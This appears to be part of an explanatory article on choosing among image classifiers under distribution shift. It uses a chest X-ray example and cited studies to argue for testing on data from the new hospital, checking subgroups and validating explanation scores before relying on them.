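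Teney and colleagues describe a real network with a similar fault. They trained it on collages of four small pictures, each of which was enough to give the right label. The network used only a few pixels of the easiest picture, a handwritten digit. It was right about 99% of the time on test collages where the digit still predicted the label. On collages where only one of the other pictures predicted the label, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

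### Why familiar data cannot settle the choice

Validation images from the first hospital have the same marker as the training images, so using the marker improves A's score on them. Teney and colleagues found a similar problem with Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They trained classifiers to rely on different features and tested them on images from two sets of new hospitals. Accuracy on familiar images was not correlated with accuracy on either set, and the classifiers that did well on one set usually differed from those that did well on the other. Accuracy at one new hospital may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy at another.

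The way a team selects networks can also change which training method looks best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods on seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others, and chose among the resulting networks using each of three rules. The first rule used validation images from the training domains. The second, leave-one-domain-out, also held back each training domain in turn and averaged the accuracy on those domains. The third, an "oracle", used validation images from the hidden domain. The study trained 45,900 networks in total.

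The table shows results for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training, average accuracy | IRM, average accuracy | IRM's rank among nine methods | IRM on Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 8th | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 6th | 36.3% |
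| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 2nd | 70.2% |

IRM's rise to second place comes almost entirely from Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour relates to the label differently in each domain. Without that dataset, IRM would rank last under the oracle rule. The selection rule therefore mattered a great deal where a shortcut changed between domains, but the study does not show that it matters as much everywhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every selection rule depends on an assumption about how the new data relate to the old, and that nobody can test this assumption beforehand.

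In 2025 and 2026, researchers were still debating how far to trust familiar validation data. On many benchmarks, networks that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that the pattern appears because most of these benchmarks leave harmful shortcuts unchanged.

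*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether correlations across a whole dataset also hold within subsets of it. Across the chest X-ray networks, accuracy on familiar images had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on 71,433 images from a new source. But for a subset of 55,000 of those new images, the correlation was −0.60, so networks that were better on familiar images tended to be worse on this subset. The researchers had searched for the subset with the most negative correlation, so it does not show what a typical new hospital would be like. They checked the result on networks not used in the search, and random subsets gave strong positive correlations. The size of the largest subset with a clear negative correlation varied widely between datasets, from three quarters of the images for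 the X-rays to 6% for a collection of drawings and photographs.

Other recent results give more support to choosing networks by their accuracy on familiar data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests networks on new combinations of known features, such as a familiar shape in a colour it never had in training. It reports that accuracy on familiar validation data was usually a better guide than accuracy on one held-out combination, although the networks chosen this way averaged about nine points below the best available. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the setting that did best in validation was not the best on at least one shifted test set in five of six searches, though the paper does not claim that this measurably reduced accuracy.

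Validation accuracy is thus a reasonable first filter, but it can't show whether A or B is the better network for the second hospital. The six steps below add the missing evidence, starting with the most direct.

### Step 1: Decide what the network is for

If the hospital will use the network only on its own patients and scanners, validation accuracy is the right criterion, and A and B are about equally good. If the network will work at the second hospital, accuracy there matters most. A team that wants to learn biology from the network may want usable explanations, and can choose the network with the most consistent maps from those that predict well, as Majdandzic and colleagues recommend for genomics.

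This step requires judgement, which no experiment can replace. The team should write down its target before seeing any results. Otherwise, with three criteria and three networks, it could justify whichever network it already preferred.

### Step 2: Shortlist by validation accuracy

Next, the team keeps the networks whose validation accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the best. All the networks labelled the same images, so only the images on which two networks disagree matter when comparing them. A got eight more images right than B. Suppose they disagreed on 120 images, with A right on 64 and B on 56. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time, so the team keeps B. C got 104 fewer images right than A, a difference of about five standard errors, so the team drops it.

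Indistinguishable networks may still differ in accuracy. With 120 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −0.7 to 1.5 points, so B could be 1.5 points worse on familiar images. With only 100 validation images, almost any network would remain a candidate. The team therefore also has to judge how large a loss it would accept.

A strict shortlist can also discard the best network. When the validation data contain a shortcut, ignoring it may lower a network's score. In one of the chest X-ray experiments by Viviano and colleagues, the training method with the lowest validation AUC had the highest test AUC. A team that suspects a shortcut and has shifted data should use that data to test every network with acceptable validation accuracy, even those clearly below the best.

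### Step 3: Test on shifted data and on subgroups

This step has the strongest evidence behind it because it measures the target directly. Suppose A and B disagree on 100 of the 500 images at the second hospital, and B is right on 65 of them and A on 35. If the two were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100 times, so the team should choose B and doesn't need an explanation score to do so.

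The data used to choose a network should come from the setting where it will be used. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested a rule for choosing a network using only the domains a team already has. The rule shortlisted 16 of 64 training settings by ordinary validation, then chose the one that did best on held-out training domains, with a penalty for uneven results. Across 14 new domains, it beat ordinary validation by only 0.1 points on average (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0), and it did worse on nine of them. The effect on single domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. The interval allows for a useful gain or a real loss, but the result gives no reason to treat familiar domains as a substitute for the new one.

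The team should also compare accuracy across subgroups, because averages can hide failures. Network C's accuracy is 71% overall but zero on patients who have the disease. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues) describes this kind of comparison as one of several stress tests. If no shifted data exist, the next best test is accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup in the familiar data. For the lung networks, that subgroup might be ill patients whose X-rays came from the ordinary scanner and so have no marker.

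Validation accuracy on small subgroups can be misleading. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes datasets in which most of the minority groups had only two validation images each. Validation results for these groups were too optimistic and sometimes pointed to the wrong training settings. A network that guesses between two labels has a one in four chance of getting both images right, so at least one of 20 such networks almost certainly will. With 100 images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points.

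### Step 4: Test the explanation score

If two networks are still tied, the team may want to use an explanation score, but it should first check that the score works for its data and type of network. The simplest check is whether the score distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, since some explanation maps hardly change when the weights are random.

In a harder check, the team plants a shortcut itself. It trains five networks on the original images and five on copies in which most images of ill patients have a small tag, then calculates the score for all ten on images without the tag. If the score ranks all five sound networks above the other five, the result is unlikely to be chance, which would produce that ranking only one time in 252. With three networks of each kind, the probability is one in 20. Salience entropy could well fail this test, because relying on a small tag may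 make the maps more concentrated. The team should repeat the test with a shortcut that has no particular location, such as a change in brightness, because maps that reveal a tag can fail to reveal that a network relies on blur.

Researchers have begun to check other interpretability scores in a similar way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether scores for sparse autoencoders stay the same when only the random seed changes, agree with known answers, and distinguish networks at different stages of training. It cites earlier work in which random features matched trained ones on several such scores.

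There are good reasons for this step, but it depends partly on judgement. A planted tag may not resemble the shortcut the networks learned, and a score can pass both checks without adding to what the team already knows from accuracy.

### Step 5: Use the score for ties and for inspection

A recent experiment with a different kind of internal score shows why an interpretability score should have such a limited role. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 48 networks to predict properties of molecules, proteins and drugs. Their score measures the average strength of a network's internal activity on training examples, and lower values are meant to be better. On the molecular tasks, networks with lower scores tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, even after the researchers controlled for architecture and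 learning rate.

The score was still unreliable for choosing a network, because a network with a small gap can predict poorly. On one protein task, the score usually picked a network in which nearly every unit was inactive and whose predictions were almost constant, like network C when it labels every patient healthy. After removing such networks, the researchers combined the score with validation loss. This significantly improved the choice in one of the four main tests but worsened it in another, where validation was least informative and a second signal was most needed. Nagarsekar and colleagues recommend using such measures only as auxiliary diagnostics until one beats validation at picking the best network.

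Nobody seems to have tested explanation scores under distribution shift as thoroughly as their score, which is not an explanation score. Using an explanation score to break a tie is therefore a judgement call. It does little harm when the candidates really are tied, but the team could just as reasonably choose the network that is cheapest to run.

Entropy is better used to decide which networks' maps to inspect. C's entropy of 0.45 is far below that of the other networks, which is a reason to look at its maps. If they highlight the corner, the team can add or remove the marker and count how many predictions change. The same test would expose A's partial reliance on the marker.

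### Step 6: Confirm the choice on untouched data

Because part of the winner's lead may be luck, the team should set aside some images from the second hospital at the start and use them once, after choosing. If B is right on 84% of 500 such images, its true accuracy there is probably between about 81% and 87%. No patient should have images in both this set and the one used for choosing, since two X-rays of the same person are not independent. If the team switches to another network after a disappointing result, it needs new images to confirm that choice.

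A team that plans to reuse a selection rule has to confirm the rule as well as the network. Zaveri designed the rule in step 3 using results from two datasets, then finalized it before testing it on two others. Evaluating it on the first two datasets would have given a biased estimate of its value. The evidence for this step is strong, but how many images to set aside is again a judgement.

### When there are no labelled data from the new conditions

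A team that has images from the new hospital but no labels can estimate each network's accuracy from its confidence or from the agreement between networks. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and finds that they fail when the data contain subgroups with a strong shortcut, the kind of problem the team most needs to detect. On subgroups without a strong shortcut, the five methods it tested had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 with true accuracy.

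*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) is more optimistic. Its method estimates accuracy from familiar labelled images and unlabelled new ones, and it reports choices nearly as good as those made with labels from the new conditions. The method was developed for networks that adapt to the new images during training, so it may not work as well for networks trained without this adaptation. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) adds that the reliability of rankings based on estimated accuracy depends on how well the estimates capture the ways a network fails.

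If a team has no images from the new hospital, it can use an explanation score as a reason to examine a network more closely, and a suspicious map as a reason to test the network on edited images. If that test confirms that the network relies on a shortcut, the team has good grounds to reject it. A good score does not justify claiming that the network will work at the new hospital.

If several networks remain tied, the team can keep more than one. In the example, A and B agree on 400 of the 500 images from the second hospital and are both right on 355 (89%) of those. If a radiologist read the other 100, the hospital could use the networks for four fifths of its patients, with higher accuracy than either network has alone. Networks with the same shortcut can agree on wrong answers, so keeping several makes sense only if they seem to rely on different evidence.

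The team should withhold deployment if mistakes would be serious, nobody would catch them, and it has no evidence from the new conditions. It should also withhold deployment if every candidate relies on a shortcut that will be missing in those conditions. These are judgements about risk rather than statistical results. In the meantime, the hospital can record the network's predictions without showing them to doctors and compare them with the final diagnoses. After a few months it would have the labelled data it lacked.

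### What the evidence costs

Testing on new data often takes fewer images than expected. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images from the new hospitals, fewer than 1,000. Accuracy on this sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. The classifiers differed widely, so a team with more similar candidates would need more images to tell them apart.

A team can also label fewer images by choosing which ones to label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) develops this approach. In the example, the 400 images on which A and B agree cannot affect which is more accurate, because A and B are either both right or both wrong on each one. Labelling only the other 100 would have shown the same 30-image lead for B. The team would still need a random sample of labelled images to estimate B's overall accuracy.

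Explanation scores take expert time or computation to produce. Annotation overlap requires an expert to outline the relevant regions. If an outline takes five minutes and a diagnosis takes one, the expert could label 500 images from the second hospital in the time needed to outline the disease in 100 familiar images. Retraining stability needs no annotations, but comparing three recipes with ten networks each takes 30 training runs. The planted-shortcut test takes ten more runs for each shortcut.

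When the team can get more images from the conditions of use, labelling them is nearly always the better use of effort for predictive reliability. Outlines are easier to justify when doctors will use the maps and the team has to know whether the maps are accurate. Retraining is worthwhile if the team will use the same recipe repeatedly, because it shows how much the results depend on chance. For a single choice between A and B, the same effort would be more useful on X-rays from the second hospital.
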